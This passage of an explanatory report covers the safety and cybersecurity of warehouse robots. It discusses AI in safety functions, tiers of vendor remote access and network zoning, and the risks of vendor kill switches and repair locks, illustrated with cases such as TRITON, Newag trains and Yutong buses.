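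**The manufacturer must enable the machine to record how its software-based safety systems reach decisions, and to keep each record for a year.** The records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. For a speed filter, a useful record would contain the measured distance, the planner's command and the speed the filter allowed. At 20 decisions a second and 100 bytes each, this comes to about 63 gigabytes per robot per year, which is cheap to store. If an AI system detects people in camera images of 1 megabyte each, storing every image would take 10,000 times as much space. The Regulation does not make clear whether it requires the images, but without them an investigator may learn that the system detected nobody but not why.

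**Changes the machine learns must not create a hazardous situation.** Suppose the planner learns from thousands of stops that the brakes usually achieve 1.2 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 1.0. Using that value would raise the speed limit for 0.8 metres of clear floor from 1.0 to 1.07 metres per second. The planner may use the new value to predict arrival times, but it must not enter it into the filter, because with a heavier load the robot would need more room to stop than the filter calculates.

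A manufacturer can meet the last requirement by freezing the whole model before the sale, which simplifies testing but prevents the robot from adapting to a new warehouse layout. If the planner instead learns behind a fixed filter, the robot can still adapt. This is the better choice if the filter covers all the serious hazards; otherwise, freezing the model is better.

### Can AI be part of a safety function?

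So far the AI has been outside the protection. Some makers want to put it inside, mainly to recognise people.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT. Agarwal's experiments give a small example of why. A vision-language model had to name the object that the filter should protect. In 6 of 624 attempts, it gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected something else. The overall collision rate was identical to the rate when the researchers supplied the correct description, so it did not reveal these errors.

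The agencies' advice about language models does not rule out all AI, and the same guidance lists small, pre-trained models in local controllers that help keep a process in a known safe state. The agencies are cautious about these too, warning that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards OT requires and that existing technical standards for AI mostly target office IT. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, although a person who can approve each change to a control program can hardly approve each movement of a robot.

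The best argument for using AI in safety functions is that conventional sensors can miss people too, such as a technician under a rack or the man under the forklift's forks in Washington. A camera with a trained model could recognise a person in either position. It could also distinguish a person from a strip of plastic film, which would reduce the false stops that tempt workers to bypass protection.

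The argument is strong if the AI can only add protection. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 1,000, and a camera recognises 95% of those it misses. Together they miss one in 20,000. The camera needs no safety certificate, provided the scanner keeps its full authority to stop the machine and the risk assessment does not count on the camera. The camera will cause some additional false stops.

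It is much harder to justify AI that permits something, such as driving on at full speed because the camera has classified an obstacle as a pallet. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. Performance level d, the second highest, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the camera must miss fewer than one person in ten million. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker would need about 30 million encounters without a miss, which would take a fleet of 150 robots running day and night more than two years.

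Attempts to certify such functions have not solved this problem. Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor for humanoid stops satisfies safety integrity level 2, but this is unconvincing for the reason given earlier. Makers also lack an agreed method to follow because ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI software. Buyers of the humanoid that Agility plans to operate without a fence should ask which detection still works if the robot's AI misses someone, and how fast the robot moves until that detection responds.

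## What may a vendor do to a machine through a remote connection?

The permission a vendor needs should depend on what the remote connection lets the vendor do. Reading a motor's temperature remotely endangers hardly anyone, but shrinking a scanner's stop zone can leave people without protection. A vendor's engineer may also be able to change things that an AI planner must never touch, such as the speed limit or the program in the safety controller.

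### Six levels of access

| Level | Example in the warehouse | What could go wrong | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Motor temperatures, fault logs | Outsiders learn how the site works and where it is weak | A standing agreement on which data leave the site |
| Diagnose | Querying a controller, running a self-test | An old device crashes during the test | Site staff open the connection for a set time |
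| Change production settings | Stacking pattern, suction of the gripper | A stack topples or a box falls | Site staff approve each change |
| Update software | A new planner for the mobile robots | New faults, or odd behaviour after the restart | A review, a backup, a planned stop and tests |
| Change safety settings | Stop zone, speed limit, safety program | Protection disappears without any visible sign | All of the above, plus a new risk assessment and tests of the safety functions on site |
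| Command motion | Moving the arm out of a jam | The arm hits somebody | Someone on site has emptied the cell and can stop the arm |

Even the first level has risks. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information stay valuable to attackers for years. They add that short-lived readings can persist in an AI model trained on them, so the agreement should also settle whether the vendor may train AI on the data.

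At the second level, the danger is mostly to old equipment. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA and four other US government bodies, warns that an ordinary network scan can knock an older device offline. "Zero trust" means checking every attempt at access anew instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network.

A site could reasonably swap the last two levels and put safety settings at the top. A motion command can injure somebody at once, but its effect ends with the movement. A wrong stop zone may endanger everyone who passes the robot until somebody finds the mistake.

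A setting's name doesn't reliably show its level. Any value the risk assessment relies on is a safety setting, whichever menu it appears in. The engineer who raised the robots' speed overnight in the earlier example probably thought of speed as a production setting, but the change doubled the stopping distance.

Access at one level can give access at a higher one. Anyone who can replace the software in the arm's local controller can make the arm move, unless the safety controller keeps the power off. A site should therefore base its decision to grant access on the most an account could do, which may be far more than the engineer intends. CISA points out that sites often want remote access to be read-only or limited to emergency changes, but cannot enforce this without a system for managing privileged accounts.

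*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends a stricter separation, in which systems for monitoring and analysis have no direct control over equipment. For example, a vendor's cloud service that predicts when a bearing will fail does not need to stop or start the motor.

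The same levels should apply if the vendor uses an AI agent instead of an engineer to diagnose the fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise logging an AI system under a separate identity from those of people and ordinary machines. They also want operators to control when the AI features in a vendor's product are on.

### Intrusions through trusted connections

According to CISA's April guide, attackers have compromised software updates from trusted vendors and exploited insecure, unrestricted remote access that sites had given to vendors and operators. The guide does not report how many such cases there have been.

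In 2017 attackers moved from the office network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, through its operational technology network, to the safety controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. They then installed software that gave them complete remote control of those controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. A joint advisory by CISA, the FBI and the US Department of Energy describes the plant as an oil refinery.

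Such an attack may cause no harm at first. The plant could have run normally for months until pressure rose too high and the emergency shutdown failed. Luckily for the staff, the attackers' software contained bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The attackers later broke into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

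A vendor connection that leads straight to a safety controller would let an attacker skip most of the steps needed to reach it, although the FBI does not trace this attack to a vendor connection. The FBI warns that attackers could design similar software for other makes of safety controller.

The NCSC has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI urged organisations to strengthen their defences, particularly for online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers can access.

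These warnings cover organisations of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks factory machines. They matter here because NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster and with less effort. A forgotten vendor account with a default password may have gone unnoticed for five years because nobody had time to look for it, but automated tools make the search much easier.

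### Zones, one-way data and the safety controller

NCSC recommends dividing a site's network according to the model in the IEC 62443 series. Devices with similar security needs form a zone, and zones communicate only through defined paths called conduits. Without these divisions, a contractor who connects to one machine may be able to reach all the others. In the warehouse, the maker of the mobile robots could then change settings on the stacking arm, which another firm may have built.

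The warehouse could have five zones:

- the office network;
- a buffer zone, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ;
- the fleet server and the mobile robots;
- the stacking arm with its local controller and conveyor;
- the safety controllers.

A vendor's engineer connects only to what CISA calls a jump host, a server in the buffer zone that checks the engineer's identity, records the session and relays it to a single machine. NCSC adds that every connection should start from inside the OT network, so that the site doesn't have to accept incoming connections from the internet. The jump host needs prompt security updates because an attacker who takes it over may be able to reach every machine it serves.

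Companies divide office networks too, but mainly to contain break-ins and manage access. In OT, according to CISA, the main purpose is to protect the physical process. CISA uses the definition of OT in SP 800-82, a guide to OT security by NIST, the US standards institute. That definition also covers systems that control access to a building, so the warehouse needs to put its electronic door locks in a zone too.

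Many vendors only need to read data, so the site can use a one-way export. The controllers send their readings to a database, the database sends a copy to the buffer zone, and the vendor reads the copy. Firewall rules can keep the traffic one-way, but a careless change to the rules can allow traffic back in. A data diode prevents this in hardware. It typically uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the vendor cannot send a command back through it, even with valid passwords.

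The diode lets the vendor find a fault but not correct it remotely, and the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. The site should number the messages so that the receiver can detect any that are missing. NCSC advises against adding a second diode in the opposite direction because it restores the two-way connection. NCSC suggests considering hardware such as diodes where the threat or the risk is high, so a small warehouse may manage with a well-maintained firewall.

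The safety controllers need the most separation. The FBI's advice after the 2017 attack includes the following measures:

- Put safety systems on an isolated network, and send their data out through a one-way gateway.
- Lock the controllers in cabinets.
- Connect the computers that program them to no other network.
- Control who holds the key that switches a controller to programming mode, and show operators an alarm whenever it is in that mode.

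The warehouse can't completely isolate its safety controllers, because they have to exchange stop signals with moving robots. But the conduit for these signals doesn't have to carry new programs, since the site can require anyone who wants to change a safety program to plug a laptop in at the cabinet and turn the key. The key matters even more for products that run the safety program and the production program on the same processor, because no firewall can separate the two.

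A firewall that inspects the content of messages can let an engineer read a value but stop them from changing it. If the connection is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt the messages first, which makes it worth attacking.

### One repair of the stacking arm

Suppose the stacking arm has begun to stop about once an hour because its vacuum gripper signals a weak grip. The vendor's service office is 600 kilometres away.

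1. The shift leader asks the vendor for help. The vendor names the engineer, the machine, the level of access and the time needed.
2. The maintenance technician on site calls the vendor back on the number in the contract and approves the session. NCSC recommends verifying that maintenance is genuine, because attackers can hide behind it.
3. The site activates an account for this engineer alone. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password and expires after two hours.
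4. The engineer logs in to the intermediate server, which records everything and gives access only to the arm's controller.
5. At first the engineer can only read. The data show that the gripper reaches 50 kilopascals of suction on a new type of box with porous cardboard, while the arm requires 60.

The engineer proposes lowering the requirement to 45 kilopascals. This looks like a production setting, but the suction also holds the box when the arm swings it sideways. The available friction is

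*F = μ(pA − mg)*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *p* the suction, *A* the area of the suction cups and *mg* the weight of the box. For a 15-kilogram box, cups with a total area of 0.01 square metres and a coefficient of 0.5, this gives

*0.5 × (600 − 147) ≈ 226 N at 60 kPa*

*0.5 × (450 − 147) ≈ 151 N at 45 kPa*

Swinging the box at 10 metres per second squared takes 150 newtons. The lower suction leaves almost no margin, so a box could slide off and fly towards the fence. If the engineer also reduces the acceleration to 6.5 metres per second squared, the arm needs only 98 newtons, and the margin is slightly larger than at the original settings. CISA recommends an engineering review and a safety review before any change, and these should catch mistakes such as lowering the suction without lowering the acceleration. The session continues after the reviews.

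6. The technician checks that nobody is in the cell, closes the gate and padlocks the motors' power off. The controller has its own supply and stays on.
7. The technician turns a key switch on the cabinet. Until then, the controller accepts no changes over the connection.
8. The engineer makes a full backup, enters the two new values and makes another backup. The technician compares the values on the local panel with the approved ones.
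9. The technician turns the key switch back, removes the padlock and tests the emergency stop, the gate switch and the light curtain. With the cell still empty, the arm then lifts the heaviest box, first slowly and then at its new normal speed.
10. The technician restarts production from the local panel. The engineer can watch the data but has no start command.
11. The site closes the account and the connection, and the technician checks that no other route is still open, such as a support program left running on a laptop.

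The key switch in step 7 should physically interrupt the path for changes. If it only sets a value in the controller's software, an intruder who controls the software can set that value too. The padlock in step 6 protects the technician even if every other measure fails.

If the connection breaks during step 8, the controller might receive the lower suction value but not the lower acceleration value, so it should keep its old values until it has received and checked the complete set.

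### Why new safety software needs new tests

The session above changed no safety software. If it had, the site would also have had to validate the safety functions, which means testing them on the actual machine to confirm that they still do what the risk assessment requires.

A small change can invalidate an earlier safety-distance calculation. Suppose an update adds useful fault detection to the safety controller but makes it 50 milliseconds slower. If the light curtain was at exactly the required distance, it is now 8 centimetres too close to the arm to protect a person walking in. The vendor could test the update for weeks without discovering this, because the problem depends on where the site mounted the curtain and how worn the brakes are.

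A digital signature indicates that the file came from someone who holds the vendor's signing key and that nobody altered it on the way. The tests are still needed because a signature does not show that the program suits this particular arm, and attackers who have broken into the vendor may be able to sign a malicious update.

Installing an update on a few machines first helps with ordinary faults. Suppose a new planner makes a robot freeze once in 200 operating hours. If the warehouse tries it on one robot for a week of 16-hour days, or 112 hours, the chance of seeing the fault is

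*1 − e<sup>−112/200</sup> ≈ 43%*

With three robots it rises to 81%. But a fault in a safety function may show up only when somebody needs it, so the three robots could run normally all week with a failed scanner. Somebody has to trigger each affected safety function on purpose to check that it works.

If the vendor can demonstrate which functions use the code changed in an update, the site can concentrate its testing on those functions and briefly check the rest. The Machinery Regulation helps by requiring the manufacturer to supply the special equipment needed for testing and, where appropriate, a description of the test procedures.

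The Regulation is less clear about the vendor's own changes. Its ban on dangerous changes to settings covers those made by the machine or its operators and does not mention the manufacturer. However, a vendor must revise the risk assessment before changing the limits of the safety functions. An update that the manufacturer planned also falls outside the Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification". This exclusion affects the vendor's legal duties, but planning an update does not make an untested stop function safer.

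### What the machine must record

In section 1.1.9 of Annex III, the European Parliament and Council set rules against "corruption", which covers both accidents and attacks. The section allows remote connections but attaches these duties to them:

- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately. The same protection applies to hardware that gives access to critical software.
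- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, "legitimate or illegitimate", and of changes to the software or its configuration. Where relevant, this also applies to the hardware that gives access.

Both the vendor's routine remote sessions and break-ins must leave a record. This is sensible because the two can look alike, especially if an intruder uses a real engineer's account. Displaying software versions is also useful, because a technician who finds version 4.2 on eleven robots and 4.3 on the twelfth has good reason to call the vendor before the shift starts.

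Where the circumstances and risks call for it, Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazardous situation. After the official warnings about suppliers' connections, a manufacturer could hardly argue that an attack through one was unforeseeable.

The same section requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must remain available for five years after the upload. If an engineer changes a parameter without uploading anything, it is unclear when the five years begin. A cautious manufacturer would count from the intervention.

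Like the one-year records of safety decisions described earlier, this log is meant only for national authorities. A warehouse that wants to know who changed a speed limit last March cannot count on seeing it, so the contract should give the site its own copy. That copy should be stored off the machine, because an intruder who controls the machine may be able to delete its records. CISA advises sending session logs out of the OT network over a path that cannot be used to control that network.

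The log can also help prevent an accident. At every start, the safety controller can compare its settings with the last approved set and keep the motors disabled if they differ. In the overnight example, the robots would then have stood still on Tuesday morning until somebody had checked the new speed.

### Open for the vendor, or closed by default?

Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says that more interconnected OT networks help meet the needs of businesses and their customers. The practical argument for a remote connection is mostly that it saves time. Suppose the arm has twelve faults a year that need the vendor, and the vendor can fix half of them remotely in two hours each, instead of the 24 hours each would take with a site visit. The connection then saves 132 hours of downtime or manual stacking a year.

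Remote diagnosis can also prevent some of the maintenance accidents described earlier. If an engineer can find a faulty sensor from the data, nobody has to stand next to the arm looking for it.

Vendors also argue that they need access to fix security flaws quickly, an argument that became stronger in 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system inside many industrial devices, had corrected more than a thousand flaws in one month. A site that takes three months to approve an update leaves known flaws open for that long.

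But the most exposed devices are rarely the ones that protect people. CISA recommends updating remote access systems and devices at the network's edge frequently, and updating the equipment behind them during planned maintenance windows unless a flaw is unusually dangerous. The warehouse can therefore update its intermediate server within days and its safety controllers after proper tests. Until the controllers are updated, it can block the paths an attacker would need.

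Operators who keep remote connections closed by default argue that this gives attackers less time to use them. A connection that is open for two hours a month is available to an attacker about 0.3% of the time. This figure overstates the benefit, because an attacker with a stolen account can wait for the next session or request one, although someone on site would have to approve the request.

The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If a site has ten, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing its access credentials to an attacker, the chance that at least one will is

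*1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%*

If each supplier has separate, time-limited access, the site can cut off a hacked supplier and keep working with the others. NCSC advises sites to plan for this and to check whether their contracts let them switch from remote support to visits. Visits also carry risk, because an engineer's infected laptop can bring malware past the site's firewalls.

Keeping connections closed fails if opening them takes too long. CISA warns that slow access can lead people to set up their own unapproved systems. A technician who has waited three hours for approval may connect a mobile router to the arm's cabinet, leaving the site with an open connection that nobody monitors. Approval should take minutes, and somebody on every shift should be able to give it.

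A small warehouse with no technician at night could run a one-way data export continuously, so that the vendor can diagnose a fault overnight and have the repair ready when the first shift arrives. The arm stands still for a few hours, which costs money but endangers nobody. For real emergencies, NCSC accepts accounts that bypass the usual controls, provided that any attempt to use one sets off the highest alarm. Such an account should not permit changes to safety settings. The site should own it, because a vendor who can bypass every control can also switch the machine off.

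## Should a vendor be able to switch off a customer's machine?

A vendor that discovers a dangerous fault should be able to stop its customers' machines quickly, but people on site should decide when the machines run again. After an ordinary stop, they can check the area and restart the machine. If the vendor disables the machine, they can't restart it even if nothing is wrong with it, and the decision passes to a company that may be on another continent.

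An owner can lose a working machine in four ways:

| What happens | Example in the warehouse | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | The robots will not start after a command from their maker | A person at the vendor, or an intruder with the vendor's account |
| Expired licence | The fleet server stops assigning trips on 1 January | A date |
| Repair lock | A robot will not start after an outside firm has replaced a motor | A condition in the robot's own software |
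| End of a cloud service | Nobody can log in, because the server that checked the passwords is gone | The vendor's decision to close the server |

Disconnecting a machine from the internet prevents the vendor from disabling it remotely, but doesn't remove a repair lock already in its software. If the machine renews its licence or checks passwords online, disconnecting it can also cause the licence to expire or lock users out.

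### Warehouse robots whose makers withdrew

In March 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots worked in other companies' warehouses. Kiva said it would keep selling to other retailers, but Amazon took its whole production, and support for outside customers ended in April 2015, according to Robohub's *Filling the void left by Kiva Systems’ 2012 acquisition by Amazon* (2016). TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry* reports that in 2014 Amazon told one of those customers, Quiet Logistics, which shipped online orders for other firms, that it could not use the robots once its agreement expired. Quiet Logistics' managers found no replacement on the market and later started their own robot maker, Locus Robotics. Amazon could end a customer's use of the robots through the contract alone, without needing a remote switch.

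Customers of Fetch Robotics had less warning. Zebra Technologies bought the company in 2021 and began to wind it down in December 2025. Less than two months earlier, Zebra had announced that a logistics firm newly using its robots expected to pick goods 42% faster. About a quarter of the staff were to stay until March 2026 to look after robots already in use, according to Automated Warehouse's *Zebra Technologies winds down mobile robot group acquired with Fetch*. In April, Skild AI (2026), which develops AI models for robots, announced that it had bought the division. Skild plans to support the existing robots but may not develop them further, according to *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (Hernández Dalas, 2026), a repost from The Robot Report. For about four months, owners could not know who would maintain their robots after March, though nobody switched the robots off.

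An insolvent maker may be unable to honour its support contracts. Attabotics, a Canadian maker of automated storage systems, laid off most of its roughly 200 employees in 2025. Automated Warehouse's *Attabotics files for bankruptcy as ASRS firm lays off staff* reports liabilities of $73.5 million and assets of $32 million, including 160 patents. Automated Warehouse's *Attabotics gets a new life at LaFayette Systems* reports that the business later resumed under a new owner with several of its veteran engineers. This was fortunate for customers, who had no say in whether anyone would buy the business.

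Even a solvent company may not keep its promise to support a machine. When the robot vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023, its parent company said the cloud service would run for at least five more years. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* reports that the company began phasing the service out in late 2025, and owners could no longer control their vacuums through the app. The parent company said it could no longer run such old systems safely under newer security standards and regulations. That concern is serious, because an old server that nobody maintains is easy to attack, and it is also a good reason not to buy a half-tonne robot that depends on a vendor's server.

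### Chipmaking machines and buses

ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC with its most advanced machines. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the two companies could disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to its article, which appeared in the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so the switch is plausible but unconfirmed. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* attributes the ability to TSMC as well, so the switch, if it exists, may not be a case of a vendor acting against its customer.

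In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese maker Yutong could reach the battery and power supply controls of its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive software over the air. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* notes that Yutong has this access legitimately, for maintenance.

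Yutong rejected the conclusion. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports the company's claim that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through software. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports its claim that updates need the operator's explicit approval and do not affect vehicle control. The first claim doesn't contradict Ruter, because a bus that loses battery power will stop even if nobody touches its steering, brakes or accelerator. Yutong and Ruter disagree about whether an update could reach the power supply without the operator's consent. Ruter described this as a possibility and did not report that Yutong had ever done it.

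Ruter kept the buses but changed their connection. All traffic to a bus's critical functions takes a single path, which Ruter can easily cut. Ruter is also introducing a delay so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A warehouse could delay updates to its robots too, but it would need the vendor's help to inspect encrypted ones. Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as their systems become more integrated, so before signing a contract, a buyer should ask for a single connection that it can cut.

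### Locks in Polish trains

The best-known dispute over repair locks concerns the Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag. An independent workshop, SPS, hired a group of hackers called Dragon Sector to find out why trains in its care would not run. According to RAILTARGET, the hackers found that the software contained the coordinates of Polish repair workshops and completely disabled a train that spent more than ten days at certain ones. The software reportedly also stopped trains after an unauthorised part replacement or after a million kilometres. Railway Technology reports that, according to Dragon Sector, nobody can update this software remotely. If so, the locks were already on board and needed no command from outside.

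Newag (2025) denies that it caused faults and calls the accusation an absurdity and a lie. It argues that maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and that its reputation depends on reliable trains. This is a fair point about motive, but only examining the code can settle what it does. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* calls the evidence against the company ample. Newag also demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains because hacked trains might be unsafe, while Dragon Sector says the trains still run on the original software.

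Newag has sued the workshop and the hackers in two courts for a total of about $3 million, according to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*. Techdirt criticises the company for claiming both that the hackers modified the software and that they did not. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that Polish competition authorities and prosecutors have also taken up the matter.

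Whatever the courts decide, the reported conditions help distinguish a safety check from a commercial lock. A warehouse robot with a new scanner should not drive until a test confirms that the scanner detects an object at the required distance. Any competent technician can do that test, whoever employs them. The workshop's location is not evidence of whether the scanner works. A limit on distance travelled is harder to judge. It may be a sensible inspection interval if it appears in the manual, but an owner cannot plan for an undisclosed limit.

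### The case for a remote switch

The best reason for a remote switch is a dangerous defect that the maker discovers after the sale. In 2019 an electrical fault in a robot's charging unit started a fire in a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado. Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce (2025), in *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future*, describe how the other robots kept running while the fire spread and the fire detection system failed. The fire burned for four days, and rebuilding cost £100 million. If an outside vendor had made these robots and found the same fault at another site the day before, an email warning might have gone unread over a weekend, but a remote command would have arrived in seconds. To be useful, that command would have had to stop the charging as well as the robots' movement, because robots still charging could have caught fire.

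Theft is a weaker reason to let a vendor switch off a customer's machines, because the owner can control the anti-theft lock instead. The robots could require a digital key from a server in the warehouse whenever they start, so a stolen robot would not start elsewhere. The owner would need to keep a spare key in a safe, since a server failure could otherwise stop the whole fleet from starting.

Sanctions or an invasion, such as one of Taiwan, put the vendor in a different position because the machine's user may be someone the vendor must not help. The vendor can often meet this obligation by withholding parts, updates and engineers, which leaves the machine to wear out over months. That is too slow to stop an army from using an advanced machine the following week, but few warehouse robots raise that problem.

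### The case against it

A distant vendor cannot tell what each machine is doing when the command arrives. Suppose each of the dozen mobile robots spends a twentieth of its time in front of an exit or on a route that first-aiders use. If all of them stop at once, the chance that at least one is in the way is

*1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%*

A worker who presses a stop button usually stops one robot or one aisle, and is there to deal with the result.

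A switch also gives the vendor leverage in disputes over prices or unpaid invoices, even if the vendor never uses it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's directions against the customer's interests, so even a well-meaning vendor cannot guarantee that it will never switch the machine off.

One vendor account may be more useful to an attacker than access to a hundred warehouses. Ruter's experts found security holes in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The platform's provider has since fixed them. A former engineer at a robot maker told Rodríguez García and colleagues that the worst case would be an attack on a provider that reached its customers through the maintenance and update channel.

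Suppose a vendor has 200 customers, each with one warehouse and 12 robots. Each year, there is a 2% chance that an intruder disables a given warehouse's fleet, and a 0.5% chance that an intruder disables all 2,400 robots through the vendor. Attacks on single warehouses then disable an average of 48 robots a year, and attacks on the vendor an average of only 12. But an attack on the vendor, expected about once in 200 years, stops every customer's robots at once. If the vendor has 20 engineers and each can restore one site a day, the last customers wait ten days, and they would struggle to borrow capacity from competitors that use the same vendor.

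Such stoppages are expensive. After three robots collided and started another fire at an Ocado warehouse, the automation was down for several days. Rodríguez García and colleagues estimate that this led to about 300,000 cancelled orders and £35 million in lost sales. In November 2024 a ransomware attack on the software provider Blue Yonder disrupted the system that the supermarket chain Morrisons used to manage its fresh food warehouses, and most of them had to go back to manual work. That is much harder in dense storage systems where only robots can reach the goods.

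### A stop request in the example warehouse

A middle position lets the vendor request a stop, provided that the machine carries it out safely, local staff can see who ordered it, and basic operation does not depend on the vendor. Suppose the maker of the mobile robots learns at ten in the morning that some of its batteries can overheat while charging.

1. **The request reaches the site.** It names the sender, the reason, the affected robots and the action required. The site's own server checks the signature and alerts the shift leader.
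2. **The robots finish safely.** They stop charging and get no new trips. Each one sets down its pallet and parks away from exits, chargers and the other robots.
3. **Everybody can see what happened.** The display on each robot shows that the maker requested the stop at 10:02 because of a battery fault. Without this, a worker might take it for a blocked wheel and reach underneath.
4. **The shift leader calls the vendor** on the number in the contract and confirms that the request is genuine.
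5. **The site decides what runs again.** Eight robots have batteries from the faulty batch and stay parked. A technician checks the other four and restarts them.

A robot with a fault in its brakes or scanner shouldn't drive to a parking spot, so the vendor needs two kinds of request, one for parking and one for stopping on the spot. The robots should carry out either request even if nobody answers the alert, since the warehouse may be empty at night.

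An intruder with the vendor's account could send a false request. Staff would then check and restart the robots, and the warehouse would lose perhaps an hour instead of ten days. It could then block the vendor's connection and keep working.

It is harder to decide whether the site may restart a robot against the vendor's warning. The vendor loses little from an unnecessary stop and a lot from a fire, so it will tend to be overcautious. But a site manager with late deliveries may be reckless, and the supervisors at the Alabama car parts factory ignored a lockout procedure that was much easier to understand than a battery fault. A reasonable compromise is to let a named person restart the robots after recording a reason and setting restrictions, such as charging only outdoors while somebody watches. The drawback is that some people will still misjudge the risk, and someone could get hurt who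 would have been safe if only the vendor could unlock the robots.

An expired licence is easier to handle, because it endangers nobody. The robots should keep driving, charging and accepting trips that staff enter by hand. The vendor can turn off route optimisation and monthly reports. If that slows the fleet from 120 pallets an hour to 96, the warehouse stays open and the owner still has a good reason to renew.

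### What to agree before buying

The trial described earlier, a shift without internet, would not reveal whether a machine will stop later because it cannot renew a 30-day licence or because a two-year security certificate has expired. Before accepting the system, the site can set the clocks on a test robot and a test server past every expiry date and check that both still work.

The notice period should be as long as it takes to replace the machines. If choosing a new supplier takes three months, delivery six, and installation and testing three more, the warehouse needs a year. With 90 days' notice, it would spend nine months without robots. The contract should require the same notice before the vendor ends the cloud service, spare parts or security updates. It should also bind any company that buys the vendor, because robot makers are sold often, as Fetch has been.

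The site should keep its own copies of the maps, speed limits, safety program, user accounts and installation files. It has to be able to restore them without the vendor, and could test this each year on one robot. Encryption can make restoring them harder, and Rodríguez García and colleagues heard that technology providers sometimes use it more to lock in customers than to keep out attackers.

Software escrow protects customers if a vendor becomes insolvent or ends support. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which releases it to customers if either happens. The deposit also needs the build tools, instructions and every new version, or the customer will receive a program that no longer matches its robots. Many machines accept only software that carries the vendor's digital signature, so the customer also needs a way to install its own version. Handing over the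 vendor's signing key would be risky, because anyone who stole it could sign software for every customer. A separate key for each site limits the damage from a theft, provided the key works only after the code is released and only with a physical switch on the machine.

Even then, a warehouse with a dozen robots is unlikely to employ anyone who can maintain the code or reassess a changed safety program. A small site may benefit more if the vendor has to deliver a final version that works without its cloud, preferably at the time of purchase, because an insolvent vendor may have no engineers left to write it.

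Finally, the contract should give the owner control over AI features, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. Fetch's customers may soon need such a clause, because Skild plans to build its own AI model into the robots. A warehouse that assessed its robots with a conventional planner should be able to keep that planner without losing security updates, so the vendor must supply those updates separately from the AI model. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers about signs that an AI feature can give bad advice or act inappropriately, which owners need to know when deciding whether to use it.

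### What the Data Act and repair laws add

The European Union's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since September 2025. It entitles users of connected products, including industrial machines, to the data that their use generates and lets them have it sent to others, such as an independent repair firm. If the stacking arm's gripper loses suction, that firm can ask for the pressure readings to help find the fault. The user and the data holder may agree to restrict this access where it would undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people.

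But the Act gives no right to the machine's software and does not oblige a vendor to keep a server running. It presumes that a contract term is unfair if one company imposed it on another and the term allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. This protection covers only terms about data and related duties. A warehouse operator might use it to challenge the sudden end of a data service, but would find it harder to challenge a lock on the motors. The Act also makes it easier to switch cloud providers, which helps little if only one company's software can steer the robots.

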